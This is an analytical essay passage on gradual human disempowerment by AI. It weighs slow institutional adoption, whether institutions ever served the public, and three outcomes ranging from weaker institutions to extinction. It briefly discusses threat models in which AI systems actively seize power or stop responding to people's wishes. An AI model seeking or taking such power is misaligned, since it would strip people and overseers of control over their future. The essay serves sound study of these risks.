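Organisations may also change too slowly for people to lose their influence soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which include much of the work of governing. Jedlička criticises gradual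 scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people steadily lose power.

Slow adoption would give people time to reform their institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues urge. But gradual disempowerment doesn't have to happen quickly, and slow change is easier to miss, especially when an institution is preoccupied with crises. Uneven AI capabilities could even make drift more likely, if institutions automate what they can check and neglect the rest. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt short timetables, but it is weaker evidence about where the process would end.

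### Did institutions ever serve people?

The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on the premise that today's institutions serve people fairly well. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that are regularly indifferent, and sometimes harmful, to the people caught up in them. They simplify a complicated world, for example by reducing a family's situation to a few boxes on a form. The essay presents AI as another such system, part of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago. If people have lived that long with systems that nobody fully controls, another one may cause serious problems without causing a catastrophe.

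The best reply is that older systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, couldn't work without people. A clerk could bend a rule, factory workers could strike, and shops needed customers with wages. These systems could ignore particular individuals but not the whole population. AI may be the first technology that could let them ignore everyone.

A more radical objection is that institutions may never have aimed at human flourishing. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government policy on 1,779 issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that a majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups. On this view, the public had lost much of its influence before modern AI existed.

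Kulveit and colleagues need to show only that today's institutions satisfy people's preferences to some extent and could become worse. They don't claim that these institutions are just. Gilens and Page's findings may even strengthen part of this argument. If votes have little effect on policy, something else must explain why governments provide schools, roads and hospitals. Perhaps even elites who ignore voters need educated and healthy workers, and AI could weaken that need.

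### Three outcomes that need different assumptions

Discussions of gradual disempowerment often run together three outcomes that differ greatly in how bad they would be and how much they assume.

| Outcome | What it would take | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some institutions serve people worse | AI-driven pressure weakens an institution's purpose, and the people who lose out can't push back | Harm from automated welfare systems, though no confirmed goal shift |
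| The public lastingly loses influence | AI replaces much of the work, taxes and military service that people now provide, many institutions drift in the same direction, and elections and courts fail to stop them | Autocracies that live on oil |
| Existential catastrophe | The loss is worldwide and permanent, and people either die out or lose any prospect of a good future | No direct precedent |

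The public could lose its influence while a few people kept theirs. In Carvalho's scenario, economic and political elites no longer need the rest of the population, so they dismantle public education and other egalitarian institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that may be unlikely. It depends on AI that performs as well as people across most cognitive work. Replacing people in much of the remaining, physical work would also require capable robots.

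*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "disenfranchisement" for something more extreme, in which humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world run by one human dictator wouldn't qualify, however little say everyone else had. Bales distinguishes this from "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food and shelter. In principle, people could live comfortably without any say in where civilisation was heading.

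Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to have immense power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power. An account of gradual disempowerment has to explain how they could gain that much power without seizing it, or how institutions could exclude people even if the AI systems did not seek power.

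Predicting extinction requires still more assumptions. *Position* argues that extinction could follow from permanent disempowerment because human flourishing takes substantial resources, which might be used for something else if people were no longer needed. But supporting people could also become cheap relative to the economy. In the earlier example, giving people their original income would take about 6 percent of the economy after 30 years and, if growth continued at the same rate, about 0.6 percent after 60 years, though rising prices for land and energy would increase the cost.

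People would then be left without support only if nobody in control was willing to spend even that much on them. A government or an AI system that no longer responds to people's wishes might still keep them alive, so extinction requires much deeper indifference than the loss of political influence does. People might also live comfortably but never again shape their future, and whether that would be a catastrophe is partly a moral question. The answer might depend on whether someone cares mainly about welfare or also values self-government.

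Some researchers have published probabilities for these outcomes, but without a derivation that others could check, the numbers add little to the argument.
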